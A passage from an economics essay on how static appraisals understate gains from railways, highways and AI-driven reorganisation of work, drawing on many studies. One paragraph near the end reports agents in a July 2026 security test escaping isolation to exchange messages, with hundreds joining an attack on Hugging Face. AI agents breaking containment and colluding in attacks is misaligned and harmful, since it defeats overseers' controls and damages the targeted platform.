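Planning rules also affect the benefits. Hörcher and Graham assume that the authorities allow slightly more building around five central stations. If they allowed 5% more, the total benefit would be over 50% higher than with no extra building, though part of that increase would come from the extra building even without a railway. The simple method cannot include this effect. But when Hörcher and Graham simulated 250 other transport improvements in London, the two methods generally agreed, and the simple one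 tended to give the higher figure.

Nobody yet knows which estimate was right. The line opened just after the peak of the pandemic, which also changed commuting and the property market. Hörcher and Graham report that a 2024 evaluation by the engineering firm Arup left the causal effect to later studies. Remote work might have reduced the value of being close to other firms, but *Working from home, productivity and the spatial diffusion of urban wage premiums* (Kent Eliasson, 2025) finds that large, dense Swedish cities have kept their advantage.

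### Firms near new roads

Official road evaluations focus on traffic, journey times and crashes, so most of the evidence on gains from denser cities and larger labour markets comes from academic studies of firms and local economies.

*New road infrastructure* (Gibbons, Lyytikäinen, Overman and colleagues, 2019) followed British workplaces as new roads cut journey times around them. Places whose access improved more ended up with more businesses and jobs. Existing firms employed fewer people than before, but their output per worker and wages rose. The likely explanation is that the roads attracted businesses that depend on transport, and these competed with existing firms for workers.

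This is evidence of a real response that an appraisal with fixed land use leaves out. It is weaker evidence of a national gain, because the study compares places near a road with others slightly less affected by it. If a road draws 100 jobs from one district to another, the comparison shows a difference of 200 jobs (100 lost in one and 100 gained in the other), although the country has gained none.

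In *The wider local impacts of new roads* (2022), Morten Welde and Eivind Tveter studied how ten Norwegian projects affected the local economy. The effects varied between projects and were mostly modest. Norwegian planners had underestimated traffic on many of their roads, but heavier traffic than forecast does not necessarily mean that the surrounding towns boomed.

Riukula and Väänänen (2026), in *Who Gains from Agglomeration?*, examined how transport improvements affected firms' accounts. Doubling a workplace's accessibility raised its employment by 8.7%. It had no statistically significant effect on value added per worker, although the official formula would predict a gain of about 3%. Other operating costs per worker rose by 6.1%. Riukula and Väänänen think this reflects higher rents, and they conclude that most of the gain went to workers and property owners.

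The firms may still have become more productive. If accountants deduct rent before calculating value added, a firm that produces more but pays the difference to its landlord will show no improvement. But an appraiser cannot just add the higher rents to the road's benefits. People also pay more for premises that are quicker to reach, so part of the increase reflects travellers' time savings, which would be counted twice.

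## What did whole highway and railway networks add to the economy?

Comparing firms near a new road with firms further away cannot show what the road did for the country, and a national network makes the comparison even harder. By 1890 railways crossed most of the settled United States and affected prices even in places they did not reach, so there were no unaffected counties for comparison. Economists instead measure how much the network changed each county's access to customers and suppliers, then use a model of the whole economy to estimate what the country would have lost without the network.

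### Market access

A place's market access is the sum of the markets it can reach, each discounted by the cost of reaching it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, a study of American railways, calculate it for each county as:

market access = the sum, over all other counties, of (population there × τ^(−θ))

Here τ is the delivered price of a good divided by its price at the factory gate, and θ determines how quickly trade falls as delivery gets more expensive. The formula is much like effective density, with customers in place of jobs.

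In the late nineteenth century, moving a ton one mile cost about 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by boat and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents each time workers transferred it. For a factory selling to a city of 100,000 people 500 miles away, delivery costs $4.15 a ton if there is a railway station next door. Without railways, a wagon has to carry the goods 20 miles to a river, and delivery costs $8.07 a ton, including $4.62 for the wagon trip. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that an average ton was worth $38.70 and that θ was 3.05. With these values, the formula counts the city as 73,000 customers with the railway and 56,000 without it.

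A county can gain market access without getting any track. If a new line in Ohio makes it cheaper to ship goods from Iowa to New York, Iowa's market access rises. A county can also lose market access, because the full version of the formula gives a city less weight if many other places can reach it cheaply. A river port may therefore suffer when railways bring rivals to customers that only it used to serve.

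Measuring market access also helps separate the effect of railways from growth that might have happened anyway. Railway companies built lines where they expected growth, but much of the change in a county's market access came from lines built far away. Hornbeck and Rotemberg got similar results after controlling for construction in and around each county.

### Fogel's estimate and the value of land

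Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) put the social savings from railways in 1890 at 2.7% of national output, a little more than one year of productivity growth in American manufacturing at the time. Fogel thought the true loss from having no railways would have been smaller, because people would have shipped less and farmed nearer to rivers and canals. Hornbeck (2025) points out in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* that this implies no single technology can account for much of a country's growth.

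*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) uses farmland values to estimate what railways added to the economy. In its general equilibrium model, workers and capital leave a county that becomes worse connected until they earn as much as they could elsewhere. Land cannot move, so landowners bear the loss. The paper estimates how much land prices rose with market access, then calculates that without railways farmland would have lost about 60% of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2% of national output.

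Donaldson and Hornbeck let trade, prices and population all adjust, and still got an answer close to Fogel's static estimate. Their 2012 draft had put the loss at 6.3%, about double Fogel's figure, before they revised it down.

### Why Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is so much larger

Donaldson and Hornbeck assumed that firms produced the efficient amount. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped that assumption and estimated that without railways American productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower.

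Their explanation starts with the gap between what factories earned and what they spent. According to county-level census data, manufacturers spent about $80 on materials, wages and capital for every $100 of sales. If a factory can double its output by doubling everything it uses, another $80 of inputs would produce another $100 of goods. Factories should therefore have expanded, but something stopped them. They may have restricted output to keep prices high, or been unable to borrow. Either would create a wedge, like the one at the factory that charged $120 for a machine that cost $100 to make.

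Railways then gave these factories more customers and cheaper materials, and the factories grew. An extra 24% rise in a county's market access between 1860 and 1880 raised its manufacturing revenue by about 19%, and its manufacturers' spending on inputs rose by nearly the same percentage. If a county's sales rise from $100 to $120 and its costs from $80 to $96, its surplus rises from $20 to $24, even though its factories have become no better at turning materials and labour into goods. The railways raised the surplus by expanding production in places where each extra dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar of goods, without shrinking the wedges.

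Some of the workers and materials would have come from other counties with wedges of their own, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg use their model to estimate the national gain. Their estimate depends heavily on what happens to the population.

In their main case, people could have settled abroad instead, so the American population falls until the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railways. That takes a fall of 66%. Materials, labour and capital all shrink by roughly two thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms. The average gap is about 13 cents per dollar of sales across the economy, and total sales are 1.6 times GDP because firms also sell to each other. Multiplying the three gives most of the answer:

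0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234, or a fall of about 21%

The other roughly six points come from production moving away from the counties with the widest gaps. If the population stays the same, only this movement matters much, and the loss from wedges is 5.5%.

These losses are on top of the direct cost of moving goods without railways, which Fogel estimated at 2.7%. Adding that to the 5.5% gives 8.2%, three times his estimate. In their main case, Hornbeck and Rotemberg also add lost land value, worth about 3.5% of output, for a total of about 30%, or 11 times Fogel's estimate.

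Fogel's figure is no longer an upper limit when there are wedges, because the goods that people would have stopped making without railways were worth more than they cost to make. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways returned 48% a year to society on the money invested, of which the railway companies captured only 7%.

Fogel had also argued that Americans could have built more canals instead of railways. According to Hornbeck and Rotemberg, the extra canals he proposed would have avoided only 12% of the loss from having no railways. Keeping the railways but doubling their freight rates would have done much less harm, lowering productivity by 8.7%.

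### Doubts about the 27%

The estimate has barely changed from the loss of about 25% in an earlier version, which the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarised. The 99% confidence interval of 24.7% to 26.9% allows only for sampling error in the wedges, which matters far less than the assumptions behind the estimate.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg treat all revenue not spent on materials, wages or capital as surplus, so any spending on insurance or advertising would be counted as part of the wedge. They calculate firms' capital costs using mortgage interest rates, which averaged 8% and do not cover wear and tear. When they assume no wedge on capital, the loss falls to 20.2%.

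They have no comparable accounts for farms and other businesses, so they assume these had the same wedges as local factories. If only manufacturing had wedges, the loss would be 16.5%. The result also depends on factories being able to expand without becoming less efficient. If an owner could not supervise twice as many workers equally well, part of the surplus was a reward for the owner's skill, and expansion would have been worth less.

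Migration is the largest uncertainty. The foreign-born and the white children of foreign-born parents made up about a third of the population in 1890. If the United States had lost that many people, productivity would have fallen by 14%, half the headline figure.

If the migrants had stayed in Europe and European factories also had wedges, those factories would have produced some of the surplus that American ones lost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate only the loss to the United States, so their figure does not include this offset. The same objection applies when a town grows by taking workers from its neighbours.

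The 8.2% figure may be too low. When nobody can leave, real wages in the model fall by 33%, mainly because goods cost more and people crowd onto the land near water. A loss that large for workers is hard to reconcile with a total loss of 8.2%, whose direct cost comes from Fogel instead of the model.

There is good evidence that better-connected counties expanded and that their firms earned more than they spent. The national total is much less certain, because nobody can observe an America without railways. Even so, a wedge a third as large would add about 9% to the main estimate, more than three times Fogel's whole figure. The case for a large understatement therefore does not depend on the exact size of the wedge, but it does depend on the railways having brought in a great many workers.

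### What the Interstates did for productivity

Interstate highways make up about 1% of American paved road mileage but carry a quarter of all traffic. As with railways, economists studying their effect on productivity must separate cause from effect, because a growing economy may build more roads.

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve, tested whether roads raise productivity in *Roads to Prosperity?* (1999). If they do, industries that use many vehicles should benefit more than industries that use few, a pattern there would be no reason to expect if growth merely paid for roads. Fernald found that productivity in vehicle-intensive industries did rise faster when road-building was rapid, and slowed more when road-building slowed after 1973.

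Taken at face value, Fernald's estimates mean that roads added about 1.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth before 1973 and about 0.4 afterwards. Over 20 years, 1.4 points a year would raise output by about a third. These estimates cover all roads, not just the Interstates, and they come from comparing industries, which does not directly measure the gain to the whole economy. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its decline after 1973. Fernald concluded that the Interstates gave productivity a large one-time boost. A second network would not be very valuable because the first already connects the country's cities.

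Ishaq Nadiri and Theofanis Mamuneas found a similar decline in research described in the Federal Highway Administration's *Highways and the Economy*. They estimated that highway investment returned about 35% a year to society in the 1950s and 1960s, and about 10% in the 1980s. For comparison, the English schemes in the 2019 review produced annual benefits worth about 12% of their cost. Earlier economists who compared total public investment with total output had reported large effects, but critics argued that the two had simply risen together. Nadiri and Mamuneas looked at costs in 35 industries instead, which is more convincing, though the agency that paid for the work also builds highways.

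Their later estimates, which include benefits to consumers, give an average return of 34% from 1949 to 2000. By the end of that period the return had fallen to about the interest rate on long-term bonds.

A static appraisal in 1956 might have missed much of the early gain. These studies do not show this directly, because nobody has compared the returns they estimate with what appraisers at the time predicted for the same roads.

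### Warehouses and stock

Some of the gain came from firms keeping less stock. A factory that cannot rely on deliveries has to store spare parts, which ties up money and space. Chad Shirley and Clifford Winston measured this in *Firm inventory behavior and the returns from highway infrastructure investments* (2004), using data on individual American plants. The savings from smaller inventories gave highway spending a return of more than 15% a year in the 1970s, but less than 5% in the 1980s and 1990s.

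India provides a cleaner test because its government upgraded the Golden Quadrilateral, a highway linking four large cities, long after many firms had settled along the route. Saugato Datta found in *The impact of improved highways on Indian firms* (2012) that firms on the improved roads cut their stock of materials by 6 to 12 days' worth of production and were more likely to have changed their main supplier.

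Firms can keep reorganising after a network is finished. By the logistics industry's own annual estimates, American firms' spending on transport, storage and stock fell from about 16% of GDP in 1981 to under 10% twenty years later, although most of the Interstates had been open for years by 1981. The roads explain only part of this fall, because Congress had deregulated trucking in 1980, interest rates fell, and firms began to track stock by computer. The roads were probably necessary for just-in-time delivery but not sufficient.

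As with Polaroid's warehouses, an appraisal already counts most of these savings if its traffic forecast includes the extra deliveries.

### Taking the Interstates away

Economists have also removed the Interstates from models of the modern economy. Allen and Arkolakis, in a 2013 draft of *Trade and the Topography of the Spatial Economy*, estimated that the system raised welfare by 3.47%. The version published in 2014 gives 1.1% to 1.4%. A later note, *Replication of Allen & Arkolakis 2014* (2021), corrects mistakes in the trade data and raises the top of the range to 1.6%.

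Jaworski, Kitchens and Nigai got a much larger figure in *Highways and Globalization* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 27938, 2020). In a 2022 revision, they estimate that removing the Interstates would cut GDP by about $601 billion a year in 2012 dollars, or 3.8%.

People often quote this result as $742 billion. According to an article in Heartland Daily News, that is the same estimate in 2021 dollars, and it covers only the movement of goods. The Reason Foundation, in *The costs and benefits of rebuilding the Interstates*, compares it with the roughly $1 trillion that rebuilding the system would cost. But the published version by Jaworski, Kitchens and Nigai (2023) lowers the estimate to between $421 billion and $578 billion. If those figures are also in 2012 dollars, the range in 2021 dollars is about $520 billion to $710 billion.

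The system costs far less than any of these figures. Construction cost about $560 billion in 2007 dollars. At 5% a year, that comes to $28 billion, and maintenance and improvements bring the annual cost to about $52 billion. Allen and Arkolakis's estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion a year is three to four times that.

Jaworski and colleagues switched off parts of their model to find out why their estimate was so much larger:

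| Version of the model | Loss without the Interstates, billions of 2012 dollars |
|---|---|
| Full model | 601 |
| Workers cannot move | 602 |
| No congestion | 474 |
| Firms do not buy materials from each other | 239 |

Letting workers move makes almost no difference to the estimate. Theory suggests this result for small changes, but removing the Interstates is a large one. Congestion matters because lorries would crowd onto other roads without the Interstates.

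Purchases between firms account for most of the difference from Allen and Arkolakis. Slower roads raise the cost of taking steel to a car plant and then the car to a dealer, but an appraiser who counts lorries includes both trips.

Jaworski and colleagues also infer the cost of slower journeys from how much less states trade when they are further apart. For food, their estimates imply that each extra hour on the road costs about 2.3% of the cargo's value. That is about $900 on a $40,000 load, whereas a lorry and its driver cost well under $100 an hour. Delay also has a cost, but David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated in *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013) that a full day in transit costs between 0.6% and 2.1% of a cargo's value.

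States may trade less with distant states for reasons that faster roads would not change, such as having fewer business contacts there. If the model includes this in the effect of driving time, it will overstate the value of the Interstates. But firms may have made some of those contacts because the roads were fast.

American trucking earned about $640 billion in 2012, by the industry's count. Jaworski and colleagues find that journeys between states would take 34% longer on average without Interstates. If all trucking costs rose by that much, shippers would pay about $220 billion more, or 1.4% of GDP. This rough static estimate is probably too high, since many trucks never use an Interstate and fuel costs would rise by less than driving time. The published estimate of $421 billion to $578 billion is about two to two and a half times as large, while Allen and Arkolakis's range is roughly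 the same as the static figure.

TRIP's *America's Interstate Highway System at 70* (2026), an industry-funded report, gives the only published static estimate for the whole system: the Interstates save Americans $65 billion a year by reducing crashes and congestion. Models of trade in goods leave out most of that benefit, so it would make more sense to add this figure to the freight savings than to compare the two.

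### One road at a time

The value of a whole network does not show what the next mile is worth. In the 2022 working paper, removing Interstate 5, on the west coast, would cost the country $26.3 billion a year. California, Oregon and Washington would together lose more, $28.1 billion, because some of their business would move to other states. A study of those three states alone would therefore overstate the national loss.

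Congress funded the Appalachian Development Highway System, about 2,500 miles of road, to help a poor region, but most of the benefits seem to go elsewhere. Jaworski and Kitchens (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of the Appalachian Development Highway System*, estimate that removing it would cost $44.8 billion a year, of which counties in the region would bear only $5.5 billion. Their older, simpler model had put the total at $53.7 billion. When they give firms longer to change how they produce, the loss falls to $35.1 billion. In this case, a fuller general equilibrium analysis lowered the estimate because it gave the economy more ways to adjust.

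*The Welfare Effects of Transportation Infrastructure Improvements* (Allen and Arkolakis, 2019) estimates the value of adding ten lane-miles to each of nearly 7,000 stretches of American highway. The benefit is between $10 million and $20 million a year on three quarters of them. An NBER summary of the work, *New Estimates of the Benefits of U.S. Highway Construction* (2019), puts the annual cost of the added lanes at $1.9 million in flat countryside and $6.5 million in mountains. The largest benefit, $719 million a year, is on the Long Island Expressway near New York.

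By these figures, every stretch was worth widening. This is hard to reconcile with Fernald's conclusion that new roads had stopped being unusually productive. The cost estimates are based on terrain and whether the area is urban, so they probably understate the cost of buying land and demolishing buildings in Queens. The revised paper, published in 2022, reports returns that are positive on average but vary widely between roads, both nationally and within Seattle. Those results support choosing projects carefully more than building everywhere.

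USAGE-Hwy, the American government's own economy-wide model, starts from a static appraisal. As Peter Dixon, Maureen Rimmer and Robert Waschik described in a 2017 paper, it feeds the savings in time and vehicle costs from a standard highway model into a simulation of the whole economy. The simulation can then show how higher taxes to pay for the roads, or changes in wages and exports, alter the result. But it does not include any savings on the road itself that the highway model left out.

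### What separates the large multiples from the small ones

The table compares static and economy-wide estimates as shares of national output, except for Allen and Arkolakis, who measure welfare. The static figure for the Interstates is the rough estimate based on trucking costs.

| Network and study | Static | Economy-wide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1890, Donaldson and Hornbeck | 2.7% | 3.2% | 1.2 |
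| Railways, 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 2.7% | 8.2% | 3 |
| Railways, 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population 66% lower | 2.7% | 30% | 11 |
| Interstates, Allen and Arkolakis, as corrected | 1.4% | 1.1% to 1.6% | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Interstates, Jaworski and colleagues | 1.4% | 2.7% to 3.7% | 1.9 to 2.7 |

Accounting for general equilibrium does not by itself raise the estimate far above the static figure. Donaldson and Hornbeck allowed the whole economy to adjust, and their estimate was 20% above Fogel's. The estimates reach at least three times the static figure only when firms were producing too little and the network led them to produce more. They reach 11 times only if the network also brought in workers the country would not otherwise have had.

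Hornbeck and Rotemberg report that the wedge in American manufacturing was about 0.3 in 1997, wider than their figures for the nineteenth century. A new technology that led firms with such wedges to expand greatly could therefore be worth much more than the costs it saved. The Interstates differed from the railways in being built after the continent was largely settled.

Some of the multiples also shrank as researchers improved their work. Donaldson and Hornbeck halved their first estimate, Allen and Arkolakis cut theirs by more than half, and the figures for the Interstates and the Appalachian roads both fell. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is the exception, and it depends the most on something a static appraisal leaves out by design.

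## Does AI change how work is organised in ways task-based estimates miss?

People who expect the largest gains from AI to come after firms redesign their work often point to the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Builders made such factories several storeys high to limit the length of the shafts. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one big motor and changed nothing else.

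By David's account, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and did not supply half until about 1920. By then engineers were fitting a small motor to each machine, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and stop one without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to these motors.

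A task-based estimate made in 1900 would have started with the cost of power. If power was 3% of a factory's costs and electric motors saved a third of it, the estimated gain would have been 1%. This would have left out the savings from cheaper buildings, because few people yet saw that motors could affect building costs.

Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, expects AI to follow the same path as electricity. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), he, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb distinguish a point solution, which swaps AI into one step, from a system solution, which also changes the steps around it. A hospital that uses AI to read a scan in a minute, then makes the patient wait three weeks for an appointment, has a point solution. With a system solution, the patient might see a specialist before going home. Gans thinks firms will reorganise in this way only where the gain is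 large enough to justify it. That suggests large gains eventually, but the gains from electricity took decades to arrive, and most task-based estimates cover only ten years.

### The cost of redesign

Redesign also takes time and money. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to plan a new way of using AI, and output falls to $9 million a year. Official statistics show a 10% fall in productivity because they do not count the plan as output. Output then rises to $12 million a year. The recorded gain of 20% over the original level is slightly too high, since the firm gave up $2 million of output to get it.

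Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. In their 2021 paper of that name, they estimated that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure once they counted unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software.

The J-curve is a good reason not to read much into weak productivity statistics in a technology's first years. It is less useful for predicting how large the later gain will be, because a firm that spends two years on a bad plan has the same early dip in productivity.

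### Several steps, one check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how redesigning work can save more than the sum of the savings on each step. In their model, a person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one.

Suppose an insurance clerk reads a claim, looks up the policy and writes a reply, and each step takes 20 minutes by hand. Giving a step to AI and checking the result takes 10 minutes. AI succeeds nine times out of ten, and the clerk tries again after a failure, so each step takes an average of 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 minutes. The whole claim takes about 33 minutes instead of 60.

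Now suppose the clerk lets AI do all three steps and checks only the reply. AI gets all three right in 73% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 10 minutes per attempt, the claim takes an average of 10 ÷ 0.73, or about 14 minutes. This saves 46 minutes, while the savings from using AI on each step separately add up to only 27. The Federal Highway Administration similarly argued that two road improvements together can be worth more than the sum of their separate benefits.

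This result depends on how long it takes to check the finished reply. The model assumes that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If checking the finished reply took the clerk 20 minutes, the claim would take 27 minutes, still less than the 33 it takes when the clerk checks each step. If it took 30 minutes, the claim would take 41, and checking each step would be faster. Chains should therefore work best where mistakes are easy to spot at the end, as when a program either runs or crashes.

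A chain can even include a step that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, AI is reliable at a long step and a short one, but fails 70% of the time at the step between them. If each step is assigned separately to whichever of a person or AI is faster, the work takes 35.4 units of time. If AI attempts all three, it takes 15.6, even though only about a quarter of attempts succeed, because nobody has to do or check the long step.

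The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If they alternate, the firm's best choice is to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them, and the work takes 24.2 units. Estimating the saving from each step separately would give zero in both cases.

Better AI can bring small gains for a long time and then large ones. In a two-step example, raising AI's success rate on the easier step from 50% to 92% cuts the time from 14 units to 10.3. Just above 92%, it becomes worth having AI do both steps in a row, and at 99% the time falls to 4.5 units. Today's savings may therefore be a poor guide to what firms will save once AI is slightly more reliable.

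To test the model, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's records of what people use AI for. They took the order of steps from practitioners' descriptions of business processes and, for other occupations, from a language model. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. People used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps it could do were scattered, even if the number of such steps was the same.

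This is evidence that chains exist, but it does not measure how much time they save. The finding about scattered steps also implies that exposure-based estimates are too high for some jobs.

Over a longer period, firms can also redraw jobs. A wage pays for every skill a job needs, even during hours that need none of them. The paper's example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's wage because fetching somebody else would hold up the lecture. If AI takes over the steps that need rare skills, a less trained worker may be able to do the rest. An estimate that values the saved hours at today's wages would miss this change. The model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

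### Firms as well as tasks

In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer an explanation of why AI can match people at many tasks while changing the economy little. Firms produce most goods, and a firm needs members who work well together. The paper separates competence, meaning skill at the work itself, from coordination, which determines how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows. Greater competence raises output at every firm size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

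In the paper's numerical example, a firm's best size is:

1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Most human workers in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. The table applies the same formulas to higher coordination scores, with competence fixed at 1.

| Coordination | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
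| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

At any score below 1, output per worker stays under 5.8, about twice the human level. Above 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and if buyers want enough of the product, one giant AI firm takes over the market. Productivity can still rise slowly with size. At a score of 1.05, a firm with a million copies of an AI system would produce about 11.5 per copy, four times the human level. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little ad hoc and do not offer these scenarios as forecasts.

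A task-based estimate has no input for coordination, so it would miss such a change. But the model also implies that AI might achieve less than comparisons with individuals suggest. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a combined competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the whole product. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8. Working together, they average 5 at each skill, so their combined competence is 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would do better than either of them alone but worse than the pair.

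AI agents do not yet seem close to the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, because they lost information in handovers or did not check each other's work properly. In another study, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Those agents are now old, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

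Agents can also coordinate in unwanted ways that add nothing to output. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Work that piles up at the next step

In the insurance example, the clerk's checking limits how many claims the office can handle. Software companies already face this problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submitted changes to programs as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 a month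 in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This method gives a gain of 1.46 times. Only about 12% came when developers first adopted AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. However, productive developers may also be more likely to use AI heavily.

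Reviewers could not keep up because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure can miss slower damage, such as code that works but nobody understands well enough to change.

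So the company got round the bottleneck by reorganising, much as critics of static estimates would predict, but its spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. An estimate that counts the time saved but leaves out the AI bill will be too high. He and colleagues consider the company's gain an upper bound for the industry, because the company gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects.

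Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing number of pull requests is also pushing other teams to use AI for review. In the study, 79% of developers used it to understand a change or guide their review, but only 13% to 23% let it write comments on its own.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers from the same year use AI privately and would have made a poor comparison. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that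 work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the difference with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which makes the two strong complements. Suppose a 1% increase in code raises output at the next stage by 0.5%. Doubling the code would then raise output there by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. These figures assume that people at the next stage put in no more effort. Developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing, so the long-run limit is probably higher.

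Task-based estimates can mostly account for the gap between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. A release then takes 79% as long as before, so the same team can publish 27% more releases, which is close to the increase in the data. A task-based estimate already allows for the other two thirds of the work, because it multiplies the saving on coding by coding's share of the total. Treating the 180% increase in commits as a 180% increase in software would overstate the gain.

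The extra releases may also be worth less than the old ones. Developers have launched more new apps on several large marketplaces since mid-2025, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Like the new trips on a widened road, they should not be valued the same as the existing ones. The data leave out programs that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

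### Do firms that reorganise gain more?

The most useful evidence would come from comparing firms that redesigned their work with firms that only bought the same tools, but many datasets do not distinguish the two. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists studies that group several kinds of AI together, or combine different uses into one index. In one of them, only 11% of the large American firms in the S&P 500 had integrated AI deeply into their business processes. We can therefore learn little about firms that reorganise from average results for AI users.

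An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, comes closest to a clean test. The researchers kept AI tools and training the same across a group of startups and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. The results fit an older finding that computers raised productivity mainly in firms that also changed how they worked.

Established firms may find reorganising harder than startups, which have few old routines to abandon. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that productivity at American manufacturers fell at first when they adopted AI, and that older firms lost more. Similarly, at the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% on code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, and the smaller gain could be due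 to chance.

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the gains from AI depend heavily on how much a firm changes its organisation and processes. In most of that evidence, some of the gains attributed to reorganisation may come from good management, because well-run firms may be both more willing to reorganise and more productive anyway. The startup experiment avoids this problem.

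### Effects on other firms

A firm's gain can also come at its rivals' expense, like jobs that a bypass draws from the next town. Suppose two builders each spend 50 hours bidding for the same contract, and AI cuts this to 10. If they use the other 40 hours for something else, the economy gains 80 hours of work. If both spend the time on longer bids, one still wins, and the client may be no better off. A task-based estimate would show an 80% saving in either case.

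Some AI use may even make competition for jobs work less well. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied job applications on a freelancing website. Employers used to pay more for applicants who wrote carefully tailored applications, because these took effort and were a sign of ability. Employers stopped paying more for them after language models made them easy to write. In a simulation where written applications give no information about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

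DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes how productivity statistics could understate the benefits of AI. If Amazon pays for an AI assistant and then sells the same products, it uses more resources for the same output, so measured productivity falls even if shoppers value the assistant. To correct a task-based estimate, an analyst would need to know what share of AI use cancels out across the economy, which neither DeLong's example nor the freelancing study shows.

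Other effects between firms could raise the total. Workers who learn to reorganise an office around AI can take that knowledge to their next employer. *AI Spillover is Different* argues that firms with few layers of management do most to spread AI and its gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) measures how often AI patents also fall into a firm's technical field, on the theory that a firm gains more from AI where others have already produced suitable data and methods. A task-by-task calculation does not include the benefit a firm gets from others' work in this way.

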